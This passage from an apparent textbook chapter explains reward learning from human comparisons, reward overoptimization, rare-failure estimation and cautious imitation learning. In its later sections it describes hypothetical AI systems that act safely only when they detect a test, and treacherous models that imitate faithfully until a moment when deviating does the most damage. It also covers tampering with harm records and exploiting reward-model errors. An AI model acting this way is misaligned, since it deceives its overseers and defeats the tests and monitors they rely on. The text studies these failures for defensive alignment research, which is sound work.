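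Real training data also mix answers that show their steps with answers that do not. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied such a mixture in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. Their transformers had to determine whether a string of 50 bits contains an odd number of 1s. Long demonstrations gave the running result after each bit, and short ones gave only the final result. The task is extremely hard for neural networks to learn from the short demonstrations, but the long ones break it into easy steps.

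When a quarter of the demonstrations were long, the trained model did no better than guessing if it always chose the most probable next token, even after more than ten million examples. It had learned to write correct long answers, but it had also learned how rarely they appeared in the demonstrations. When it instead chose tokens at random according to their probabilities, 25% of its answers were long. Those were correct and the short ones were guesses, so its overall accuracy was 62.5%.

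Next-token training succeeded only when the share of long demonstrations, p, was more than about a third. Every long demonstration starts by repeating the first bit of the input, and half of the short ones do too, by coincidence. After writing that bit, the model is more likely to continue than to stop only if p > (1 − p)/2, which means p > 1/3.

Tsilivis and colleagues then continued training with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its own answers were correct. Its accuracy quickly rose to 100%, and its answers became long. Suppose each round of training keeps only the correct answers and the model reproduces the resulting mixture. All the long answers are kept but only half of the short ones are, so one round raises the share of long answers from 25% to 40%, which is above the threshold.

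## Learning what people prefer from comparisons

Reinforcement learning worked well on the parity task because a program could check every answer, but no program can check whether an apology is tactful or an explanation is clear. Developers therefore ask people which of two answers they prefer. The developers then fit a reward model to these choices, which is a function that assigns a numerical score to every answer to a prompt, and train a policy to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The target is now a hidden reward function, r, that is supposed to explain people's choices.

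The usual assumption about how r produces choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and answers A and B,

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))).

If the two answers have equal rewards, the annotator picks each with probability 50%. A gap of 1 raises the better answer's chance to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. The learner fits its scores by maximum likelihood, which means minimizing the sum of ln(1 + e^(−g)) over the recorded choices, where g is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's.

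Suppose annotators prefer A to B in 80 of 100 comparisons, and B to C in 80 of 100. The best-fitting gap is ln 4, or about 1.39, for each pair. The model then predicts that A would beat C with odds of 16 to 1, or about 94% of the time, even though no annotator compared the two.

### What more comparisons cannot settle

Only differences between scores affect the choices. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) notes that adding an amount b(x) that depends only on the prompt x to every response's score leaves all preferences unchanged, because b(x) cancels in the subtraction. Comparisons therefore can't determine b(x), however many are collected.

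This does no harm when a policy only chooses among answers to the same prompt, but it matters when someone treats a score as an absolute level. Suppose a medical chatbot refers a question to a doctor whenever its best answer scores below 2. Adding 5 to every score for questions about the heart would fit the comparisons equally well, but the chatbot might then never refer those questions. Latham and Moharrami study policies that must give a protected group at least a minimum average reward. Comparisons cannot determine whether a policy meets that minimum unless someone fixes a zero point for each prompt. They can determine how much the group gains relative to the starting policy, because b(x) adds the same amount to the group's average under both policies.

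Comparisons show how much better one answer is than another only because annotators are inconsistent. If they always chose the better answer, rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5 would produce the same choices as rewards of 0, 1 and 100. A policy choosing between the middle answer and an even chance of the best or worst would choose the middle answer under the first set of rewards and the gamble under the second.

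Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues characterised this kind of ambiguity for several sources of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). Even with infinite data, several reward functions often fit equally well. But *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that identifying a single reward function is often unnecessary, because all the plausible ones may lead to the same outcome.

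### Goals behind behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all the reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal. These always include the function that gives every action a reward of zero, because every policy is optimal under it. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour is not enough to identify the reward.

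Watching the same person in different environments can help. A driver who takes the motorway may like speed or dislike traffic lights, and a day when the motorway is jammed could show which. But this assumes that the driver chooses well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's biases.

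Take someone who always chooses tea over coffee. They may prefer tea and choose well, prefer coffee and always pick what they like least, or have no preference and follow a habit. All three explanations predict the same choices, so further observation cannot separate them. In general, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour if we assume nothing about how the person turns preferences into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever policy a machine follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

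Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes both the planner and the reward. Every valid explanation must reproduce the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. The habit explanation is hardly longer than such a description. An explanation that separates what a person wants from the mistakes they make contains more information, so it is probably longer. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra symbols, so the opposite goal is about as simple as the true one. These results depend on a "reasonable" choice of programming language, and nobody has settled what counts as reasonable.

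Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs assumptions about people that it cannot deduce from observation. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. The Bradley–Terry model makes one such assumption, that annotators pick the better answer more often than the worse one. If they did the reverse, the learner would recover −r and fit the data just as well.

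### Teachers who make random mistakes

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied a teacher who flips each label independently with probability η, which is less than 1/2. Since no rule may fit all the examples, the learner picks the rule with the fewest disagreements. The target disagrees with a fraction η of the labels. A rule with error rate ε disagrees with a correct label on the inputs it gets wrong and with a flipped label on the inputs it gets right, so its rate is

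ε(1 − η) + (1 − ε)η = η + ε(1 − 2η).

Flips therefore shrink the gap between this rule and the target from ε to ε(1 − 2η). Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting the smaller gap takes about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples. That factor is 2.8 when the teacher flips 20% of labels and 25 at 40%, and at 50% the labels contain no information.

One correctly labelled equal pair was enough to tell the at-least rule from the greater-than rule. If each label has a 20% chance of being flipped, a learner that takes a majority vote needs 13 equal pairs to identify the right rule with 99% confidence. If the chance is 40%, it needs about 130.

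Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, found the same factor for preference data. They studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. With n comparisons and d parameters, their method has an error of order

(1/(1 − 2η))·√(d/n),

so the number of comparisons needed for a given error grows with 1/(1 − 2η)². The theorem assumes that the learner knows η, that the policy has a simple log-linear form, and that the starting policy's answers cover the relevant features well.

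Without a correction, flips also distort the learned preferences. Flips at rate η change a true preference probability p to p + (1 − 2p)η, according to *ROPO* (2024). If annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time, 20% flips reduce that to 74%, and the apparent reward gap falls from 2.2 to 1.05. A still ranks above B, but the reward gaps are no longer consistent across pairs. Suppose B also beats C 90% of the time before flips and 74% afterwards. A reward that fits both 74% figures predicts that A beats C 89% of the time, but A wins only 79% of the flipped comparisons. Chowdhury and colleagues correct for this by changing the loss. With 20% flips, they multiply the loss for the recorded choice by 4/3 and subtract 1/3 of the loss for the opposite choice. On average, the result equals the loss on clean data.

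Deliberate errors do much more damage. Angluin and Laird cite a result by Michael Kearns and Ming Li that, for many hypothesis classes, no learner can guarantee an error rate of ε if an adversary can replace a fraction ε of the examples. For these classes, 1% of malicious examples is enough to rule out a guarantee of 1% error. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) gives bounds for an attacker who can flip only a limited number of preference labels, but so far only for log-linear policies.

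### Systematic mistakes and disagreement

More data cannot correct a mistake that teachers make consistently. In an example from Angluin and Laird, inputs a and b are both positive. Input a makes up 10% of the data, and the teacher mislabels it 60% of the time. Input b makes up the other 90%, and the teacher mislabels it 48% of the time. The target rule, which calls both inputs positive, disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. Because most of the labels for a are wrong, the rule that calls a negative and b positive disagrees with only 47.2%. With enough data, the learner will therefore choose that rule, even though fewer than half the labels are wrong overall.

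Suppose annotators choose an answer with an invented citation over an honest one 70% of the time, because it looks better researched. Maximum likelihood then gives the answer with the invented citation an advantage of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A million more comparisons of this kind would only make that estimate more precise. The reward model has correctly learned what annotators choose, which differs from what the developer wanted.

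Annotators may also disagree in ways that no reward function can represent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two-thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. This happens if three equal groups rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB. Each majority implies a reward gap of ln 2, so the gaps around the cycle would have to add up to about 2.08, but for any reward function they add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, although no group is indifferent.

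A more detailed reward model can make such a cycle harder to avoid. A model that treats A and C as identical has no cycle to fit, but it also cannot represent the preference between them. Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's excess loss is the sum of two parts, one from distinctions the model misses and the other from preferences that no single score can fit. Finer distinctions reduce the first part but can increase the second. On data about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

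Developers can instead fit separate rewards for different people, but a new user may not match any of them. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, studied whether a model could infer a new person's reward from sample choices in its prompt. They proved that a simplified one-layer transformer fails for some people even with unlimited choices. It can succeed if the prompt also includes how long each choice took, because response times contain information about how strong a preference is. The failure is partly due to the architecture, since unlimited comparisons can determine the person's reward under the Bradley–Terry model, but this network is too simple to compute it.

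### One overrated answer in a thousand

Suppose now that the annotators are reliable and the reward model correctly scores 999 of every 1,000 answers the policy ordinarily gives. The remaining answer is worthless, but the reward model scores it higher than all the others.

In best-of-N sampling, a policy generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score. The overrated kind of answer wins whenever it appears, which happens with probability

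1 − 0.999^N.

This is about 1% for 10 samples, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. For 10,000 samples it is nearly certain.

The low error rate applies to answers as the policy normally produces them, and selecting among those answers changes their distribution. As the first section noted, if no set of inputs becomes more than ten times as probable, the error rate grows at most tenfold. Best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as probable, and it favours answers the reward model overrates. Reinforcement learning shifts the distribution in a similar way, because the policy learns to produce whatever scores well.

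Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed this trade-off. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's answers. Compared with a good policy, best-of-N falls short by at most an amount of order

R·C·ln(R/ε)/N + √(N·ε²),

where R is the largest possible reward. C is the coverage coefficient, which measures how much more often the good policy gives its answers than the starting policy does. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain an overrated one. If the worthless answer should score 0 but scores 1, then ε² = 0.001, and the second term reaches 1, the whole range of rewards, at N = 1,000. Huang and colleagues prove that in some problems best-of-N really does get worse at about this rate.

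No method can avoid the need for coverage. Huang and colleagues show that every algorithm falls short by at least a quarter of √(C·ε²) on some problem, however much computing power it uses. They also give an algorithm that matches this rate up to a constant factor and whose guarantee does not get worse as N grows. The algorithm raises an answer's probability in proportion to how far the answer's score exceeds a threshold, which limits how much any one answer can gain.

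For example, suppose 999 answers in 1,000 score 0.5 and one scores 1. With its caution parameter at a typical setting of 0.1, the method returns the top-scoring answer about 0.6% of the time, however many samples it draws, so if that answer really is the best, the method usually misses it. It limits rare successes along with rare errors because it cannot distinguish between them. On a set of school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while their method's accuracy kept rising or stayed level.

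The best method also depends on the measure of success. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) evaluates methods by how often the selected answer wins a comparison, instead of by its average reward. Best-of-N can still exploit errors in the reward model under this measure, but the paper gives a simple variant that provably avoids this and still performs optimally.

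### Keeping the policy close to where it started

Developers usually add a penalty to stop the policy from changing too much during training. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy π from the starting policy π₀, which is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y drawn from π. For best-of-N with N = 1,000, the divergence is at most about 5.9.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that whether this works depends on how large the rare errors are. Suppose one answer in a million is worthless but scores 1,000 points too high. A policy that gives this answer 1% of the time, but is otherwise unchanged, has a KL divergence of only about 0.08, but its average score rises by 10 points. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme overestimates are not rare enough, a policy can reach any score in this way without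 becoming more useful than the starting policy. If the errors are light-tailed, a weak enough penalty allows real improvement. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to be light-tailed, but they warn that future ones may not be.

### Measuring overoptimization

In an influential 2022 study, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges because they could not ask people to judge every answer. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices, then optimized policies against the proxies. As the KL divergence K grew, the gold reward rose roughly in proportion to √K and then declined. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this effect appears in both reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), DPO degrades similarly even though it has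 no separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues did not find a clear law for how the amount of preference data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers to choose from for each prompt. For every proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward across all values of N.

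This peak grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve of that form explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A ln M curve explained 99.0%, so the data distinguish it less clearly from √(ln M). The pattern also held, with a slightly worse fit, when random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels.

A simple model suggests why the gains are so slow. Suppose the true rewards of answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the learner knows nothing about the others. The best of m random draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2·ln m) above the mean. If only a fraction p of the answers suit a given prompt, the gain is at most

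σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Even with p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow with ln(pM), because faster growth risks overoptimizing the proxy.

Aouad and colleagues used the gold model to find the best N for each proxy. A developer without access to the true reward could not do this, so the peaks are better than a developer should expect in practice. They also approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting fixed samples of answers rather than training policies. They list human preferences and real policy training as next steps.

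### When the training data cover what matters

Stronger guarantees are possible if the reward has a simple form. A linear reward multiplies each known feature of an answer by a weight and adds the results. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound for linear rewards under a condition on coverage. A policy trained on n prompts falls short of the best one by at most order n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the number of prompts roughly halves the bound. The analysis assumes that the true reward is available during training, so it covers generalization to new prompts but not the errors of a reward model learned from comparisons.

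Let θ be the learned weights and θ* the true ones. The gradient that drives training is

V·(θ* − θ),

where V is a matrix that describes how the features vary among answers to the training prompts. Training stops when the gradient is zero. If the features vary in every direction, that happens only at θ = θ*, and Li and colleagues prove that with enough prompts the learner recovers the true weights exactly with high probability. If one feature counts invented citations and no answer to a training prompt contains any, the gradient never changes that weight. Exact recovery is then impossible.

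The n^(−1/2) bound still holds if, for every possible prompt and answer, the part of the features outside the directions covered in training shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. This is a strong requirement, because one new type of request that introduces a new feature would violate it. The bound also becomes weaker if the features vary only slightly in some of the covered directions.

Latham and Moharrami bound the error in rewards inferred from comparisons. If the pairs of answers differ in every feature direction, the error in the estimated weights falls as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. Because the reward is linear, accurate weights limit the error on every answer, including rare ones that an optimizer might find. Enough comparisons therefore rule out a badly overrated answer like the one in 1,000 above.

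The number of comparisons required can be very large. A policy that gives every answer some positive probability may still produce certain features too rarely for the comparisons to reveal their weights. Large reward gaps are also hard to estimate, because annotators choose the same answer almost every time. Widening the reward range from [−1, 1] to [−3, 3] multiplies the number of comparisons in Latham and Moharrami's bound by about 1,800. The bound does not automatically apply to neural reward models that learn their features and weights together. If the true reward is not linear in the chosen features, some error may remain however many comparisons the annotators make.

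## Imitation when one mistake is too many

A guarantee about averages allows a few errors, which is acceptable if someone can correct them afterwards. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a model for cases where nobody can, a problem he called "learning with catastrophes". A catastrophe is an event so bad that even one is unacceptable, such as a self-driving car speeding up in a residential street and hitting a pedestrian.

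In Christiano's model, an agent acts in a series of episodes and earns a reward in each. A judge can tell whether a record of observations and actions is catastrophic. Before the agent starts, its developer may show the judge any number of records, including invented ones. There is no time to consult the judge while the agent is acting. A single catastrophic episode counts as complete failure, so an algorithm is scored on both its probability of catastrophe and the reward it earns if none occurs.

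With unlimited computing power, the problem is easy. Before each episode, the developer runs the agent in every possible environment, adds any catastrophic record to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeats until no catastrophe remains. This works if some learnable policy avoids catastrophe in every environment. Some environments would end in disaster whatever the agent did, so this condition can hold only if the judge assesses the agent's decisions as well as the outcome.

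The number of possible environments grows exponentially with the length of an episode, so nobody can search them all. Developers instead use adversarial training, in which people or other models look for inputs that make the agent fail. If they find none, the agent may be safe, or they may have missed the inputs that would make it fail.

### What testing can certify

Suppose a system passes n independent tests, on inputs from the distribution it will meet in use, without a single failure. If its failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives

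p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

If n tests produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Certifying a rate of at most one in a million therefore takes about three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 4.7 million tests.

Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high for a system in heavy use. To keep the chance of any failure in a billion uses below 1%, the rate has to be about one in 100 billion, which would take 300 billion tests to certify.

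Like the PAC guarantee, the bound applies only to the distribution that produced the tests. A program that wrongly uses the greater-than rule for 32-bit numbers has a 99.9% chance of passing three million uniformly random tests, even though it fails whenever the two numbers are equal.

### Failures too rare to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied two ways to estimate a small probability without waiting for the event to happen. One is importance sampling, which makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model fails only when its input contains a certain phrase, which appears in one input in a million. A tester who puts the phrase in half of the test inputs will see failures at once, and can divide their frequency by 500,000 to get the true rate. If the tester picks the wrong phrase, though, they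 may see no failures. The other method extrapolates from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. Both did better than random sampling on small language models, and importance sampling did best.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to a model's answers to a question. The method alters the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, samples answers from that version, and weights each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. If 500 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, the tester could conclude only that the rate was below about 0.6%.

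*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method for estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion by dividing the event into stages. If each of nine stages follows from the one before with probability 1/10, the event has probability one in a billion, but each stage is common enough to measure.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposed a method that would estimate the probability of a catastrophe from the network's structure, without needing to find any failures. The center's article *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold together, each has probability one in a million, and the network's structure shows that they are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then 10^(−18). Estimating the probability of each condition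 takes a few million samples, while seeing one catastrophe would take about 10^18.

The estimate depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The center's first method could make this kind of mistake. It approximates the activity in each layer of the network by a simple distribution and uses that to calculate the distribution for the next layer. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes/no function of the input, and the next layer computes the same function again and checks that the two answers match. They always match, but the simple distribution doesn't record how the first answer depends on the input. The method therefore treats the answers as two independent coin tosses and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

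The Alignment Research Center hopes such estimates could expose a system that behaves well only when it detects a likely test. Such a system would occasionally misclassify a test as a real opportunity to cause harm, so its estimated probability of catastrophe would be higher than a harmless system's, even if testers never observed a catastrophe. But the system might cause harm only after receiving a signal that testers can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. The method also requires a reliable detector of catastrophes, which nobody yet knows how to build.

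In the center's early experiments, its methods did no better than importance sampling. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports more success with a later method, for networks whose weights are random. Using about as much compute as N samples would take, this method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. It relies on the weights being random, and the center is still working on extending it to trained networks.

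### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Christiano's agent has to act alone, but the imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) can hand a decision to its demonstrator before acting. A learner trained with DAgger also gets help from the demonstrator, but it can start again after making mistakes, which Cohen and colleagues' imitator can't do. They give the example of a sales representative who deals with clients by email, since nobody can restart a relationship with a real client.

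The imitator begins with a finite or countably infinite list of models of the demonstrator. Each model assigns every action a probability that may depend on everything that has happened so far. Each model also has a prior weight, and the weights add up to 1. At every step, the imitator does four things.

1. Multiply each model's prior weight by the probabilities it gave to the demonstrator's past choices, then rescale so that the weights add up to 1. The imitator's own choices don't count as evidence.
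2. Rank the models by weight. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it, where α is a small number fixed in advance.
3. Take each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. With whatever probability is left over, ask the demonstrator to choose the action.

Suppose the imitator drives a car and has kept two models, of which model 1 is correct.

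| | Brake | Steer | Accelerate | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% | – |
| Model 2 | 60% | 30% | 10% | – |
| Imitator | 60% | 30% | 0% | 10% |

When the imitator sends a query, the demonstrator brakes 70% of the time and steers 30% of the time. Overall, the car brakes 67% of the time, steers 33% of the time and never accelerates. A learner that averaged the two models with equal weights would accelerate 5% of the time, which the demonstrator would never do.

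In general, as long as the correct model is among those kept, the probability that the imitator chooses an action on its own is never higher than the demonstrator's probability of choosing it. If the imitator asks with probability θ, the total probability of any action, including the times it asks, is at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's. This is why steering rose from 30% to 33% when θ was 0.1.

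### What the theorems guarantee

The first guarantee is that the imitator will probably never drop the correct model. If that model's prior weight is w, the chance that it is ever dropped is at most α/w. The demonstrator's choices tend to favour the correct model, so one divided by its weight never rises on average. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this quantity to a share price. The chance that such a price ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k, because otherwise a buyer could profit on average by buying at the start and selling when it got there. For the imitator to drop the correct model, the model's weight has to fall from w to below α. One divided by the weight must then rise by a factor of more than w/α, which has a chance of at most α/w.

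The imitator also asks less and less often. If |A| is the number of possible actions, the sum of θ³ over all steps is on average at most

|A|·(24/w + 12)/α³.

Because this sum is finite, θ must shrink toward zero, but the total number of questions can still be unlimited. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the sum of the cubes would be about 2.6, while the imitator would ask roughly 2,000 questions in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first hundred million.

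The main theorem puts an upper limit on the probability that the imitator causes an event that the demonstrator would be unlikely to cause. If the demonstrator would never cause the event, the imitator never does either, provided that it has kept the correct model. Otherwise, the limit approaches zero as the demonstrator's probability does, but very slowly, because the event might happen mainly in the unusual runs where the imitator asks far more questions than expected.

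Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated travel agency that recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation consists of answers to four yes/no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and question, the demonstrator says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The three options for each of the 12 client-question pairs give 3^12 = 531,441 possible demonstrators. A client leaves if the recommendations become 100 times more likely under some other set of probabilities than under the one the client wants.

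With α = 10^(−14), the imitator asked an average of about 487 questions in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. On most steps no client wanted anything, so these questions covered about 4% of the roughly 12,300 recommendations. The imitator was very cautious. In one run, after 1,000 steps, its leading model gave one recommendation a probability of 22%, but the imitator used the 11% given by a model about four million times less likely.

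The general bounds are much weaker than this result. If all 531,441 models start with equal weight, the chance of ever dropping the correct one is about five in a billion. But the bound on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10^50, and the sum can't exceed 32,768 in that many steps. The bound on unlikely events is below 1 only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the event has more than 10^19 zeros after the decimal point. The theorems therefore establish what happens in the long run, and the small number of questions is an experimental result about one simple problem. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, an online post about the work, the researchers wrote that they thought the bounds could be much tighter.

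The theorems also require the list to include a correct model of the demonstrator, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person. The designer has to estimate w to choose α, and the paper offers no general method for estimating it. The results about events also assume that the world responds the same way to an action whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. And a demonstrator must always be available, and waiting for an answer must be safe.

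### How many questions a bad model can cost

A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* objected that the number of questions can grow in proportion to 1/w. Suppose there are a million equally weighted models, one of them correct. Each wrong model differs from the correct one on a single decision, and that decision is different for each model. The imitator has to ask about nearly all of those decisions, because each answer eliminates only one model.

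A realistic model of a person would have an extremely small prior weight w. If the models are programs, a common choice is to halve the weight for every extra bit of length. A program a trillion bits long then has a weight so small that no bound proportional to 1/w is useful in practice.

Cohen replied that most wrong models fail almost immediately. A model that gets an ordinary paragraph of the demonstrator's writing wrong is ruled out after one observation, so at first each question may eliminate half of the remaining weight. Later, the models that matter are treacherous ones, which predict the demonstrator perfectly until a moment when a wrong prediction would do the most damage. In his view, the number of questions then depends on how much weight the treacherous models have compared with the correct one. He also expected many of them to fail at the same important moments, so one question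 would expose several.

The commenter was less optimistic and would not have been surprised if, among programs a trillion bits long, the shortest treacherous model were 100 bits shorter than the correct one. It would then start with 2^100 times as much weight, and about 2^100 other treacherous models could also be shorter than the correct one. Cohen expected the correct model to be shorter, because a treacherous model has to compute both what the demonstrator would do and when to deviate. The commenter answered that a treacherous model might contain a more compact way of predicting people than the direct description.

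Another commenter proposed an algorithm for deterministic demonstrators who choose between two actions. It assumes that the treacherous models have a total weight of at most ε and that the correct model has a weight of at least δ. The learner acts only if the models in favour of one action outweigh the others by more than ε, or if all the remaining models agree. Otherwise it asks. Treacherous models can't decide the vote on their own, and the number of questions is of order

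ln(1/ε) + ε/δ.

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.000001, this takes about a thousand questions instead of up to a million. It doesn't help if treacherous models outweigh the correct one by a factor of 2^100.

### Learners that may decline to answer

The same trade-off between mistakes and questions appears in simpler problems. In 2008 Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh defined "knows what it knows" learning, in which a learner either answers or says it doesn't know and then sees the correct answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, all its answers must be accurate, and the number of times it declines must be limited, even if an opponent chooses the inputs.

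When the target is one of finitely many deterministic rules, the learner can avoid all mistakes by answering only when every rule in the version space agrees. Each time it declines, seeing the correct answer lets it eliminate at least one rule. To tell the at-least rule from the greater-than rule, it declines just once, on the first equal pair.

With the 1,024 cut-offs, a learner that must never make a mistake may have to decline 1,023 times. This happens if the target is 1,024 and an opponent presents 1, 2, 3 and so on, because each number eliminates only one cut-off. A learner that may make mistakes can instead give the answer that most of the remaining rules give. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of those rules, so it makes at most ten mistakes. The second learner is clearly better if a mistake is only as bad as declining, but only the first is acceptable if one mistake would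 be a catastrophe.

In selective classification, the inputs come at random from the data distribution, and success is measured by how many the learner can answer. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener showed in 2010 that a learner can avoid all errors on the inputs it answers if the target is in the hypothesis class and the learner answers only when all hypotheses in the version space agree. A cut-off learner of this kind declines inputs between the largest negative example and the smallest positive one. After 461 uniformly random examples, that gap contains about 0.4% of future inputs.

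The gap can be far larger for other classes. In the earlier class where at most one 32-bit string is negative, a learner that has seen a million random positive examples still has to decline more than 99.9% of future inputs. A PAC learner needed only 461 examples to reach a 1% error rate.

These learners eliminate rules that contradict an answer. Cohen and colleagues' imitator usually can't, because a demonstrator who sometimes acts at random may do something that is unlikely under a correct model. The imitator therefore lowers the weights of models gradually and needs a threshold such as α to decide which ones to consider.

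### Blocking actions that might be harmful

Bengio and colleagues use the same threshold to block potentially harmful actions that another system proposes, rather than to imitate anyone. Their system keeps the theories about how the world works that pass the test with α, and estimates an action's risk as the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ this estimate is never below the true probability of harm for any action at any time. This holds even if the data aren't independent.

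Suppose three theories have weights of 90%, 9% and 1%, and predict harm from some action with probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 60%. A system that blocks actions above 1% would allow this one if it used the weighted average, which is about 0.8%. With α = 0.001, the cautious system keeps all three theories, uses 60% and blocks the action. With α = 0.05, it drops the third theory and its estimate falls to 1%.

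Bengio and colleagues tested this in a simulated game with ten actions and 1,024 theories. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. With a very small α, the system blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked very little, and explosions were frequent. Values in between performed much like the ordinary average. The guarantee would hold with 95% confidence in this game only if α were below 0.00005.

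The system could in principle also guard against tampering with its own records. The theories "harm has occurred" and "the records show harm" make the same predictions until the records become inaccurate, so accurate records can't be used to distinguish them. A learner that settled on the second theory would not count falsifying the records as harm. The cautious system would keep both theories if α were small enough. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the system could block the first attempt.

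Bengio and colleagues list several unsolved problems. Some theories may fit any amount of data and still imply that harmless actions are dangerous, so the system might block too many actions. Nobody can calculate the weights exactly for realistic sets of theories. If a neural network estimates them instead, the system that proposes actions might learn to exploit the network's errors.

### Whether ordinary imitation is already safe

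*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that a sufficiently advanced system trained only to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction, even without the safeguards above. No human has gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let humanity die out if they had that control. A system that did both would be imitating people very badly, and an advanced system should imitate them well.

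This conclusion doesn't follow from a low error rate alone. A treacherous model that has not yet deviated fits the training data as well as an honest one, just as both comparison rules fit a sample with no equal pairs. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* raises this concern for imitation as well as other kinds of prediction. The learner's built-in bias might favour a model that seeks power, predicts the training data correctly, and behaves differently once deployed. The disagreement is about whether training is likely to produce such a model.

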